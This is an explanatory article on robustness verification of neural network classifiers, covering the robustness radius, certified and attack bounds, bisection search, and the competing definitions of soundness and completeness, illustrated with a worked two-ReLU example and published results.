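# Robustness verification of neural networks: the robustness radius, soundness and completeness

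## What is a robustness verifier asked to prove?

Robustness verification is the task of proving that small changes to an input do not change the label a neural network assigns to it. A robustness verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. It takes a trained network, one input, the correct label for that input, and a number ε that limits the size of the change, and it returns "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". Researchers study verification because networks that score very well on ordinary test data can fail on inputs that differ from that data by amounts no person would notice, and engineers already use networks in cars, aircraft systems and medical devices.

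Verifying ordinary software often means comparing a program with a mathematical description of what it should compute. Nobody has such a description for recognising a cat in a photograph, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that this is why we use a network for the task. Robustness doesn't require a definition of "cat". It requires only that a picture with the label "cat" keeps that label when its pixels change a little.

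### The network and its margin

A classifier with C classes is a function f that takes an input x, which is a list of n numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and returns C scores, one per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Much of the research on verification concerns feed-forward ReLU networks, which compute the scores in layers. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, write the computation this way. Start with z₁ = x. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants:

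ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢzᵢ + bᵢ

Between layers the network applies the function ReLU(t) = max(0, t) to every entry, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer has no ReLU, and its output is the list of scores. Training sets the weights and constants, which a verifier then treats as fixed.

A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we fix the state of every ReLU, the network only multiplies by constants and adds. It is therefore piecewise linear, meaning its graph is made of flat pieces joined along creases.

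For a required label y, the margin is the score of y minus the highest score of any other class:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(x)

A positive margin means that y scores higher than every other label. A margin of zero is a tie, and how to treat it is a minor matter of convention. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) counts a tie as a failure, because it says that a network assigns a label only if that label's score is strictly higher than all others.

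A network with two inputs, two ReLUs and two classes, A and B, is small enough to work by hand. Its first layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ and applies ReLU to each. Its second layer gives class A the constant score 2 and gives class B the sum of the two ReLU outputs. With A as the required label, the margin is

m(x) = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Take the input x₀ = (0, 0) as the centre. Both ReLUs output 0 there, so A wins by 2. At (0.5, 0.5) the first ReLU receives 1 and the second receives 0, and the margin falls to 1. A few more points show how the margin behaves:

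| Input (x₁, x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | A |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | tie |
| (1.2, 0.3) | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 | B |

A step of length 1 along x₂ reduces the margin by 1, and the same step along x₁ reduces it by 2, because x₁ feeds into both ReLUs.

### Adversarial examples and perturbation balls

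Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation routine to look for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They found such a change for every sample they tried, and it was usually too faint to see. One of their small networks for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, made no errors under random noise with an average size of 0.1 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), but it misclassified every image under adversarial changes averaging 0.058. Adversarial examples lie in what they call "pockets", which random sampling around an image rarely hits.

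A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation of why the pockets exist. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and an adversary may move each input by up to ε. If every move pushes the score the same way, the score shifts by as much as ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε. Random changes mostly cancel out. The paper's attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this idea to real networks. It computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the input, then moves each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images.

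To make "a small change" precise, researchers choose a norm, a way to measure the length of a change v = x − x₀. Three are common:

- ℓ1: the sum of the absolute changes, |v₁| + … + |vₙ|
- ℓ2: the ordinary straight-line distance, √(v₁² + … + vₙ²)
- ℓ∞: the largest single change, max |vᵢ|

The change (0.6, 0.6) has length 1.2 in ℓ1, about 0.85 in ℓ2 and 0.6 in ℓ∞. The perturbation ball of radius ε around x₀ is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x₀. With two inputs, it is a diamond in ℓ1, a disc in ℓ2 and a square in ℓ∞. For images, the ℓ∞ ball allows every pixel to change by up to ε at once, whereas the ℓ1 ball limits the total change across pixels and so allows a large change to a few of them. Most verification work uses ℓ∞, as does the hand-worked example, whose ball is the square with |x₁| ≤ ε and |x₂| ≤ ε.

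A network is locally robust at x₀ for the label y and radius ε if

m(x) > 0 for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

An adversarial example, or counterexample, is any input in the ball that breaks this condition. Published definitions differ in two small ways. First, Li and colleagues' survey defines the ball with a strict inequality, while most papers, including *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), include the edge, as the definition above does. In the example, this matters at ε = 1, where the tie at (1, 0) lies on the edge of the square. Second, some papers require the true label throughout the ball, while others, including Katz and colleagues', require only the label that the network gives at x₀. A network that gives x₀ and everything near it the same wrong label is robust only under the latter definition.

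### Verification as a minimisation

The definition makes a demand on infinitely many inputs, but a single number settles it. If the smallest margin in the ball is positive, then every margin in the ball is positive. Li and colleagues' survey therefore states verification as an optimisation problem. For each wrong label y′, compute

M(y, y′) = the minimum of f_y(x) − f_y′(x) over all x in the ball

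and check that the result is positive for every y′. A problem with ten classes gives nine such minimisations. Doing them one at a time loses nothing: as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, write it, the smallest overall margin equals the smallest of the separate minima. The hand-worked network has only one wrong label, so its verification problem is to minimise 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) over the square.

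For a purely linear classifier, the minimum margin is the margin at x₀ minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the margin's weights. The change that produces this minimum is the one Goodfellow and colleagues described. The formula does not apply to networks with ReLUs, because the worst direction can differ from one linear piece to the next.

Verification tools often receive the negation of the property they are meant to prove. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe an instance as a network, a property and a time limit. A typical instance has a digit classifier, one image and one ε. The property file describes a counterexample, which is an input in the ball that the network assigns to another class. A tool proves robustness by showing that no such input exists.

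### Attacks and proofs

An attack tries to solve the same minimisation problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) treats attacks as particular algorithms for this constrained optimisation. An attack evaluates the network at one point after another, and the lowest margin it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum. If that margin is zero or negative, the attack has found a counterexample to robustness, which anyone can confirm by running the network once. If it is positive, the true minimum may still be negative at a point the attack did not evaluate.

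To prove robustness, a verifier needs a positive lower bound on the margin, but not the exact minimum. In the example with ε = 0.25, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at most 0.5 everywhere in the square. Each ReLU therefore outputs at most 0.5, so class B scores at most 1 and the margin is at least 1. This argument covers every point in the square without evaluating the network at any of them.

Attacks can miss counterexamples for ordinary reasons. If ε = 1.01 in the example, the square contains counterexamples such as (1.005, 0), which has margin −0.01. The fast gradient sign method finds none of them when started at the centre, where both ReLUs receive exactly 0. Common software takes the slope of ReLU at 0 to be 0, so the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't move. Random testing often misses the counterexamples too, because they fill only about 0.5% of the square. A hundred random tests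 would all pass about 60% of the time.

More tests reduce the risk without ever removing it. Suppose someone takes ε = 0.5 and tests all 121 points of the square whose coordinates are multiples of 0.1. Now add this term to the score of class B:

300 × [ReLU(x₁ − 0.24) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.25) + ReLU(x₁ − 0.26)]

The term is zero unless x₁ lies between 0.24 and 0.26, so the altered network gives exactly the old scores at all 121 points. But at (0.25, 0) the term equals 3 and the margin is −1.5. A few extra ReLUs can add a similar narrow ridge between the points of any finite test set that leaves part of the ball untested. A tester cannot distinguish the two networks from the test results alone. A tester who also knew how fast the margin can change between neighbouring points could rule out such a ridge, but that knowledge is a claim about infinitely many inputs and needs a proof.

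Exhaustive testing is impractical even though digital images take finitely many values. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. With ε = 1/255, one of the smallest radii in common use, each value can stay the same or move one step up or down. That allows up to 3³⁰⁷² images, a number with 1,466 digits.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built real networks with this kind of hidden failure by training 26 small networks to be wrong at chosen points and right nearly everywhere around them. They then attacked each network with a strong gradient method (1,000 starting points, 5,000 steps each) and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. They kept the 206 planted counterexamples that survived, in networks with as few as ten inputs. In the two networks where they measured it, the planted points lay on average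 less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly. The experiment shows that a heavy attack can fail to find a counterexample in a ball that contains one. It doesn't measure how often such points occur by accident, because the networks were trained to hide them.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard for ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under AutoAttack. The second figure is the share of images on which the attacks failed, so it is only an upper bound on the share on which the model is robust.

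### One input, one label, one radius

A proof of local robustness covers only the inputs inside the given ball. The proof for the example at (0, 0) with ε = 0.25 does not cover the input (0.99, 0), where the margin is only 0.02 and a step of 0.05 along x₁ changes the answer to B. It also does not cover changes that are large in the chosen norm, such as rotating an image or putting a sticker on a road sign.

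Failure near a boundary between classes is not necessarily a defect, since the answer has to change somewhere. Katz and colleagues therefore see a drawback in the definition, which requires someone to choose an acceptable radius for each input. They also ran a related test on a network for aircraft collision avoidance, checking whether any score could change by 0.01 or more within a distance of 0.018 from an input. Of five arbitrary inputs, three passed and two failed.

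A designer would prefer global robustness, which is a guarantee around every possible input. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that global verifiers cannot handle networks as large as local verifiers can, so people usually check the balls around a sample of inputs and treat the result as an estimate of global robustness. The quality of this estimate depends on the data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting state and checked each on two sets of 50 inputs. The networks that did well on one set also did well on the other for handwritten digits, but this link was weak for images of frost on Mars.

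The choice of ε matters just as much. Le and Cao's ten digit-recognition networks all classified more than 99% of test images correctly. With five minutes per image, the verifier proved robustness for an average of 81.6% of the images at ε = 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008. Some of the remaining images may also be robust but take longer to prove. Because a result at one ε gives little idea of the result at the next, researchers also ask for the robustness radius, the distance up to which an input's classification is guaranteed not to change.

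## What is the robustness radius of an input?

The robustness radius of an input is the distance from that input to the nearest point where the network's answer goes wrong. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, defined it formally under the name "pointwise robustness". Their term for a network f that is locally robust at x₀ to ℓ∞ changes of up to ε is "(x₀, ε)-robust". The radius is then

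r*(x₀) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x₀, ε)-robust }

The infimum, written inf, is the greatest number that is no larger than any member of the set. Here it is the boundary between the safe radii and the failing ones. Other papers call this boundary the minimum adversarial distortion, the critical ε or the adversarial radius.

r* is the distance d from x₀ to the nearest adversarial example. The network is robust on any ball around x₀ with a radius smaller than d, because the ball contains no adversarial example, but it is not robust on a ball with a radius larger than d, which contains at least one.

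We can compute the radius for the hand-worked network. The outputs of the two ReLUs add up to 2x₁ if both are active, x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂ if only one is, and 0 if neither is. In the square where |x₁| and |x₂| are at most ε, none of these sums can exceed 2ε, and 2x₁ reaches 2ε on the right-hand edge. The smallest margin in the square is therefore 2 − 2ε. This is positive when ε < 1 and negative when ε > 1, so r* = 1 at the input (0, 0).

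The same cases give the radius at other inputs. The sum of the two ReLU outputs always equals the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁. Class A therefore fails to win exactly where x₁ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2 or x₁ − x₂ ≥ 2, and the radius is the distance to the nearest of these regions:

| Input | Margin | r* in ℓ1 | r* in ℓ2 | r* in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
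| (0.9, 0) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The inputs (0, 0) and (−1, 0) have the same margin but different radii, so a large margin does not by itself mean a large radius. Multiplying all the scores by ten would make every margin ten times larger but leave every radius unchanged. The radius also depends on the norm. The ℓ∞ length of a change is never more than its ℓ2 length, which is never more than its ℓ1 length, so the radii follow the same order. All three radii are equal at (0, 0) because (1, 0), which differs from it in only one coordinate, is a nearest failure in all three norms.

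### What happens exactly at the edge

At ε = 1, the square around (0, 0) includes the corner (1, 1), where the first ReLU outputs 2, the second outputs 0, and the two classes tie. Whether the network counts as robust at this radius depends on whether the ball includes its edge (closed) or not (open), and on whether the robustness condition requires a positive margin (strict) or also accepts a tie (non-strict).

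| Ball | Required margin | Verdict at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| closed | greater than 0 | not robust |
| closed | 0 or more | robust |
| open | greater than 0 | robust |
| open | 0 or more | robust |

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses a closed ball and accepts ties, so the network is robust at ε = 1 under its definition. Li and colleagues use an open ball and a strict inequality. The network is also robust at ε = 1 under that definition, because every point in the open square has x₁ below 1. However, their optimisation version of the problem requires the minimum margin over the ball to be positive. Over the open square the margin gets arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it, so the minimum (strictly, the infimum) is 0 and the check fails. The survey's two formulations therefore disagree at this one radius.

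Bastani and colleagues also use "greater than or equal", but for the score of the incorrect label. When they search for an input with label B, they accept any point where B scores at least as high as every other class. They therefore count the tie at (1, 1) as a failure, whereas Szász and colleagues would count it as safe.

These choices don't change r* in the example. Under all four conventions, the network is robust at radius 0.99 but not at 1.01. The behavior at radius 1 explains why the definition uses an infimum. With a closed ball and a strict inequality, the network is robust at every radius below 1 but not at 1, so there is no largest robust radius. In other networks, the treatment of ties can change r* because the margin may reach zero without turning negative. For example, the margin ReLU(1 − x₁) is zero whenever x₁ ≥ 1, so the radius at the origin is 1 if ties count as failures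 and infinite if they count as safe.

The choice between the predicted and the true label has a larger effect. Bastani and colleagues and Szász and colleagues use the predicted label, and Li and colleagues use the true one. If the correct answer at (0, 0) were B, the network's answer of A would be wrong. The radius there would still be 1 under the predicted-label definition, but it would be 0 under the true-label definition because the centre itself would be an adversarial example. An average radius over a test set therefore depends on how the researchers treated misclassified inputs.

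### Certified radius, true radius and attack distance

Papers often report a number that bounds r* and call it the robustness of the network. A certified radius is a distance that a verifier has proved safe, so if the verifier's proofs are correct it cannot exceed r*. An attack distance is the distance to the closest counterexample that an attack has found, and it cannot be less than r*:

certified radius ≤ r* ≤ attack distance

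*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) uses this division to organise the field, with formal verification giving lower bounds and adversarial testing giving upper bounds.

All three numbers are easy to find for the small network at (0, 0). Bounding each ReLU separately, as in the proof for ε = 0.25, shows that each outputs at most 2ε. The margin is then at least 2 − 4ε. This bound is positive only when ε is below 0.5, so the method can certify any radius up to that limit but not a larger one. An attack that stops at (1.2, 0.3), where B's score is higher by 0.4, gives an attack distance of 1.2. The true radius of 1 lies between these two bounds, but neither shows how far away it is.

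The gap can be much wider. Bastani and colleagues estimate the radius by finding the nearest misclassified input that leaves every ReLU in the same state as at x₀. The network is linear on the region where those states hold, so a linear program finds that input quickly. But the nearest misclassified input overall may lie outside the region. At (−1, 0), both ReLUs of the small network receive −1 and are inactive. The margin is 2 wherever they stay inactive, so the search finds no counterexample and the estimate is infinite, although the true radius is 1.5.

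These bounds also may not show which of two networks has the larger r* at an input. If network A has a certified radius of 0.03 at some image and network B has 0.02, B may still have the larger r*, because the verifier's bound may be looser for B. The ranking is certain only when one network's certified radius is greater than the other's attack distance. A better algorithm can narrow the gap between the bounds, but Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier can always certify a fixed fraction of r*. Randomised smoothing also produces radii, but they apply to a modified classifier and hold only with high probability.

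### Finding the radius from yes-or-no answers

A verifier checks robustness for one ε at a time, but bisection over ε can locate r*. If the network is robust on a ball, it is robust on every smaller ball with the same centre, because the smaller ball contains no new points. The result therefore changes from "robust" to "not robust" only once as ε grows, at r*.

Start with a range known to contain r*, such as [0, 2] for the small network, and ask about the midpoint. If the answer is "robust", the midpoint becomes the new lower end. If it is "not robust", the midpoint becomes the new upper end. With a closed ball and a strict inequality, the calls go as follows:

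| Call | ε | Answer | Range for r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | not robust | [0, 1] |
| 2 | 0.5 | robust | [0.5, 1] |
| 3 | 0.75 | robust | [0.75, 1] |
| 4 | 0.875 | robust | [0.875, 1] |
| 5 | 0.9375 | robust | [0.9375, 1] |
| 6 | 0.96875 | robust | [0.96875, 1] |
| 7 | 0.984375 | robust | [0.984375, 1] |
| 8 | 0.9921875 | robust | [0.9921875, 1] |

Each call halves the range, so its width after n calls is 2/2ⁿ, which is about 0.016 after seven calls and 0.0078 after eight. If a tie counted as safe, the first answer would be "robust" and the search would end with [1, 1.0078125], which also contains the true radius. A "not robust" answer that comes with a counterexample can save calls, because the distance to the counterexample may be well below the ε tested and can be used as the new upper end.

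The questions in such a search are closely related, so *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) saves time by reusing work from one to the next. The verifier, Marabou, splits a problem into cases according to which ReLUs are active. When it proves that a combination of ReLU states cannot produce a counterexample, it stores that combination and skips it in later questions about smaller balls. In the small network at ε = 0.9, the case with only the first ReLU active has margin 2 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.2. The case is therefore also safe at ε = 0.5, but the proof does not extend to ε = 1.5, where the same case contains counterexamples. Across radius searches and two other tasks, this reuse made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast.

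Bisection needs a definite answer from each verifier call. Suppose a verifier runs out of time on the small network whenever ε is between 0.8 and 1.1. The first call, at ε = 1, returns "unknown", which rules out neither half of the range. The search can continue below 1 for the largest radius the verifier can prove, and above 1 for the smallest radius at which it finds a counterexample. It will end with a bracket close to [0.8, 1.1], which further calls with the same time limit will not narrow. Treating "unknown" as "not robust" would give a certified radius of about 0.8 rather than r*.

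### From one input to a test set

A radius describes one input, and people who compare networks want a summary over many. Bastani and colleagues propose two statistics, both of which ignore adversarial examples farther away than a chosen ε. The adversarial frequency is the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution D has a radius of at most ε:

φ(f, ε) = Pr over x₀ from D of [ r*(x₀) ≤ ε ]

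The adversarial severity is the average radius among those inputs:

μ(f, ε) = E over x₀ from D of [ r*(x₀) | r*(x₀) ≤ ε ]

A smaller μ is worse because the adversarial examples are closer to the inputs. The frequency and severity can both be estimated from the radii of a sample of inputs. The four inputs in the first table have ℓ∞ radii of 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 1.5. With ε = 0.5, two of the four have radii of at most ε, so the frequency is 50% and the severity is (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3.

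Bastani and colleagues used attack distances instead of exact radii, and their results depended heavily on the attack. They tested LeNet, a small digit classifier with 99.08% accuracy, at ε = 20 on the 0–255 pixel scale (about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1). The optimisation routine from Szegedy and colleagues' original paper gave an adversarial frequency of 1.32%, and the linear program gave 7.15%. The fast gradient sign method found one adversarial example in 10,000 test images. An attack distance is never smaller than the exact radius, so each figure is a lower bound on the true frequency.

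They then retrained LeNet on adversarial examples from the older routine. The frequency fell by a quarter, from 1.32% to 0.99%, when measured with that routine, but only from 7.15% to 6.97% when measured with the linear program. The network had mostly learned to resist the attack that supplied its training examples, which is a reason to measure r* with something other than the attack used in training.

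As a function of ε, φ is the cumulative distribution of the radii. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, propose reporting this whole distribution instead of a single percentage. They tested 12 ordinary MNIST classifiers on the first 100 training and 100 test images, and kept the 2,301 pairs of a network and an image in which the network classified the image correctly. For each pair, they searched a grid of 200 values of ε from 0.001 to 0.399, with a limit of one hour of processor time per query, and recorded the largest value at which the verifier had proved robustness. Errors and time-outs widened the bracket beyond one grid step in 61 of the 2,301 cases.

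Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and proved robust at a given ε. It is one point on such a curve, once misclassified inputs count as failures. Comparing networks at a single ε can mislead, because their ranking can change with ε. At ε = 0.012, a widely used value, one of the networks was robust on 100% of its correctly classified training images and another on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures were 49% for the first network and 66% for the second.

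The distribution takes more computation than certified accuracy. Bosman and colleagues ran two verifier calls at a time, so that an early result from one could make the other unnecessary, and needed about 12 calls and nearly two hours per training image. Certified accuracy needs one call per image, which is enough if the application specifies ε.

They also looked for regularities that might reduce this computation. The radii of training and test images showed no significant difference. For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. This is weak evidence for that distribution because each test used about 100 images, and the test rejected it when they used 400 other images on five of the networks. They attribute the rejection to the test's behaviour on large samples of discrete data. The radius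 also depends on both the image and the network. The average rank correlation between two networks' radii was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024) found that the radii of MNIST classifiers usually differ significantly from one class to another, which a single distribution can hide.

The method works less well on networks trained to be robust. Adversarial training, which trains a network on examples generated by an attack, raised the average proved radius of one MNIST network from about 0.03 to 0.27, but it also made the radii harder to determine. The table gives results for test images from several networks, including some that classify German traffic signs. Its third column counts the images for which a question inside the final bracket ended in a time-out or a memory error.

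| Network | Training | Error inside the bracket | No question answered | Average bracket width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | ordinary | 4.9% | 0% | 0.002 |
| MNIST, fully connected | adversarial | 35.1% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.036 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | adversarial | 29.8% | 61.7% | 0.023 |

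For the first network, the bracket is as narrow as the grid allows. For the traffic-sign network, its average width exceeds 8/255 (about 0.031), a common choice of ε. Bosman and colleagues found that the questions are hardest when ε is close to r*, which is where most of the questions in a bisection search fall. They drew no general conclusions about the CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks.

### When the label ought to change

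The definition of r* treats every change of label as a failure, but some changes are reasonable. A handwritten 0 with a small tail can look like a 6 after a slight alteration, and a network that then labels it 6 is arguably correct. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. They call a counterexample a false positive if a domain expert would accept the network's new label for the altered image. The expert may accept several labels for one image.

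They ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, with 1,000 images from each dataset. Since nobody could inspect thousands of counterexamples, they used a group of other classifiers in place of the expert, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label was acceptable if about 30% of the group assigned it. By this standard, 48 of the 695 counterexamples (6.9%) for one MNIST network at ε = 0.03 were false positives, as were 12 of the 615 (1.95%) for one CIFAR-10 network. Across all the networks and radii, the rate ranged from 2.8% to 8.8% on MNIST and from 2.0% to 4.9% on CIFAR-10.

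The authors then checked the counterexamples for those two networks by eye. On MNIST they overturned 13 of the 48 false positives and found 44 more among the counterexamples that the group had judged genuine. That makes 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%. The paper prints 12.86%, which does not match its counts. The corrected rate for CIFAR-10 was 5.7%.

This affects the radius as well as the yes-or-no verdict. If the nearest counterexample really does look like a 6, r* understates the distance to the nearest real mistake. r* can also overstate this distance. A network that answers 0 throughout a ball containing some clear 6s is robust there by definition, and a verifier will correctly certify it even though the network misclassifies those 6s. In the extreme case, a network that answers 0 to everything has an infinite radius at every image of a 0.

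A defender of fixed balls can reply that the problem is the choice of ε. Bastani and colleagues intend ε to be small enough that no change within the ball would alter a person's answer. On that view, a reasonable counterexample shows that the ball was too large for that image or that the image was already ambiguous. The defender can add that almost nine in ten of the MNIST counterexamples were still genuine after the check by eye.

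The remedy that Afzal and colleagues tried also supports the defence. They changed the property so that the network could give any label that the group of classifiers accepted for the original image, and ran the MNIST tests again. Depending on the network and the radius, the verifier proved between 7 and 33 more images robust, out of 840 to 993. For the network whose counterexamples they had checked by eye, it proved only 13 more, although 79 of the original counterexamples had been reasonable. Most of those images probably had a real mistake elsewhere in the same ball. The group of classifiers had also misjudged 57 of that network's 695 counterexamples, and a proof that relies on its labels can be wrong for the same reason. A fixed ball is a cruder specification, but anyone can check a counterexample to it by measuring a distance and running the network once.

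## What do "sound" and "complete" mean?

Soundness means that a verifier is right whenever it answers "robust". Without soundness, a certified radius might not be a lower bound on r*. Completeness means that the verifier answers "robust" for every robust ball, which a bisection search needs in order to converge to r*.

Both words come from logic. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the logical definitions, in which a proof method is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. Verifiers are harder to describe because they also return verdicts other than "proved". Published definitions mostly agree on what the verdict "robust" must mean, but they differ on the other verdicts.

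### Definitions with two verdicts

Li and colleagues' survey gives a definition for algorithms that return only "true" or "false". Let A be such an algorithm. It receives a network, an input x₀, the true label y₀ and a radius ε, which together make up an instance. The definition has three clauses:

1. A is a *robustness verification* if it returns "false" on every instance whose ball contains an adversarial example.
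2. When a robustness verification returns "true", it provides a *certification* for that instance.
3. A robustness verification is *complete* if an adversarial example exists every time it returns "false". Otherwise it is *incomplete*.

Clause 1 is soundness, although the definition doesn't contain the word. If every non-robust instance gets "false", then any instance that gets "true" must be robust. An algorithm that certifies even one non-robust instance does not count as a verification under this definition. For methods that rely on random sampling, the survey also gives a weaker form of clause 1, which requires "false" for non-robust instances only with high probability.

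Clause 3 applies to every instance the algorithm might receive, so a single answer of "false" on a robust instance makes the algorithm incomplete.

When an incomplete verification returns "false", the network may fail to be robust, or the method may simply have failed to prove that it is. The hand-worked network shows both cases. Bounding each of its ReLUs separately proves that the margin around (0, 0) is at least 2 − 4ε, while the true minimum is 2 − 2ε. An algorithm that returns "true" when the proved bound is positive gives these results:

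| ε | Proved bound | Verdict | True minimum | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | true | 1.5 | robust |
| 0.75 | −1 | false | 0.5 | robust |
| 1.5 | −4 | false | −1 | not robust |

The verdict is the same at radii 0.75 and 1.5, but only the larger ball contains a counterexample. Li and colleagues also call this verdict "not verified", which describes it better.

They add that a method is complete if it computes the minimum margin exactly and checks whether it is positive. This holds except at a radius such as ε = 1 in the example, where the survey's two formulations of robustness disagree.

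### Definitions with three verdicts

Szász and colleagues allow a verifier to return "true", "false" or "unknown". They call it sound if the network is robust whenever the verdict is "true", and complete if the verdict is "true" whenever the network is robust:

sound: A = true ⇒ robust

complete: robust ⇒ A = true

This soundness condition is clause 1 turned around. The completeness condition looks different from clause 3, because it requires "true" on robust instances, whereas clause 3 restricts when an algorithm may return "false". For a verifier that always returns one of these two verdicts, the conditions are equivalent. The proof has two directions:

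- Suppose that an adversarial example exists whenever A returns "false". A robust instance has no adversarial example, so A cannot return "false" on it. The only verdict left is "true".
- Suppose that A returns "true" on every robust instance. If A returns "false" on some instance, that instance is not robust, so its ball contains an adversarial example.

The proof assumes that both definitions use the same ball, the same label and the same rule for ties. It doesn't use soundness. Soundness comes up here only because Li and colleagues define completeness for algorithms that already satisfy clause 1. A verifier that is sound and complete under either definition returns "true" on exactly the robust instances.

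The first half of the proof fails when there is a third verdict, because a verifier that cannot return "false" might still return "unknown". For example, a program that answers "unknown" to everything never returns "false", so it satisfies the condition in clause 3 without proving anything. When applying Li and colleagues' definition to a three-verdict verifier, it is sensible to count "unknown" as "false", since their "false" already includes the cases that a method could not decide. The two definitions then agree again.

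For a non-robust instance, Szász and colleagues' definitions require only that the verifier not return "true". A sound and complete verifier may therefore return "unknown" on every non-robust instance, and it never has to produce a counterexample. For the hand-worked network, one such verifier computes 2 − 2ε and returns "true" if the result is positive and "unknown" otherwise. At ε = 1.5 it returns "unknown". A user who knows that the verifier is sound and complete can infer that a counterexample exists, but has no input on which to run the network and see the wrong label. The inference also depends on the completeness proof and the code being correct.

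This affects how researchers settle disagreements between tools. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, compared eight complete verifiers. Some did not return counterexamples by default, so he counted an instance as robust when the verifiers gave conflicting answers. At the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues accepted a reported violation over a conflicting verdict only if the tool that reported it supplied a valid counterexample.

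A verifier that accepts any box of inputs can help find a counterexample even if it never returns one. The search starts by cutting the square in half and running the verifier on each half. At least one half will not get "true", so the search keeps such a half, runs the network at its centre, and repeats. In the example at ε = 1.5, the half with x₁ ≤ 0 gets "true". The other half has its centre at (0.75, 0), where the margin is 0.5, so the search cuts that half at x₁ = 0.75 and keeps the right-hand piece. The centre of that piece, (1.125, 0), is a counterexample because the margin there is −0.25. The search may also go on forever. At ε = 1, the only failures are ties on the edge x₁ = 1, and the centres at x₁ = 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on approach that edge without reaching it.

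### A definite answer, given enough time

Many papers on algorithms use "complete" in a stronger sense. Xu, Zhang and colleagues write in *Fast and Complete* (2020) that in complete verification, "given sufficient time, the verifier should give a definite "yes/no" answer". They call the process sound if a user can always trust the "yes". A verifier that returns "unknown" on every non-robust instance is complete as Szász and colleagues define the term, but not in this stronger sense.

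Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, define both terms more strictly. They call a verifier sound if it produces only valid proofs and genuine counterexamples, so soundness covers the verdict "not robust" as well as "robust". They call it complete if it produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. A verifier with both properties also satisfies Szász and colleagues' two conditions, because every proof it returns is valid and it must return a proof for any robust instance, which has no genuine counterexample.

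*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) gives two definitions of completeness. The introduction calls an algorithm complete if "whenever the property holds, the algorithm will correctly state that it holds", which matches the definition in Szász and colleagues. The chapter on the verification problem instead requires that the solver never return "unknown" and that it return "violated" only when the property is actually violated. That chapter lists termination, which means finishing in a finite number of steps, as a separate property.

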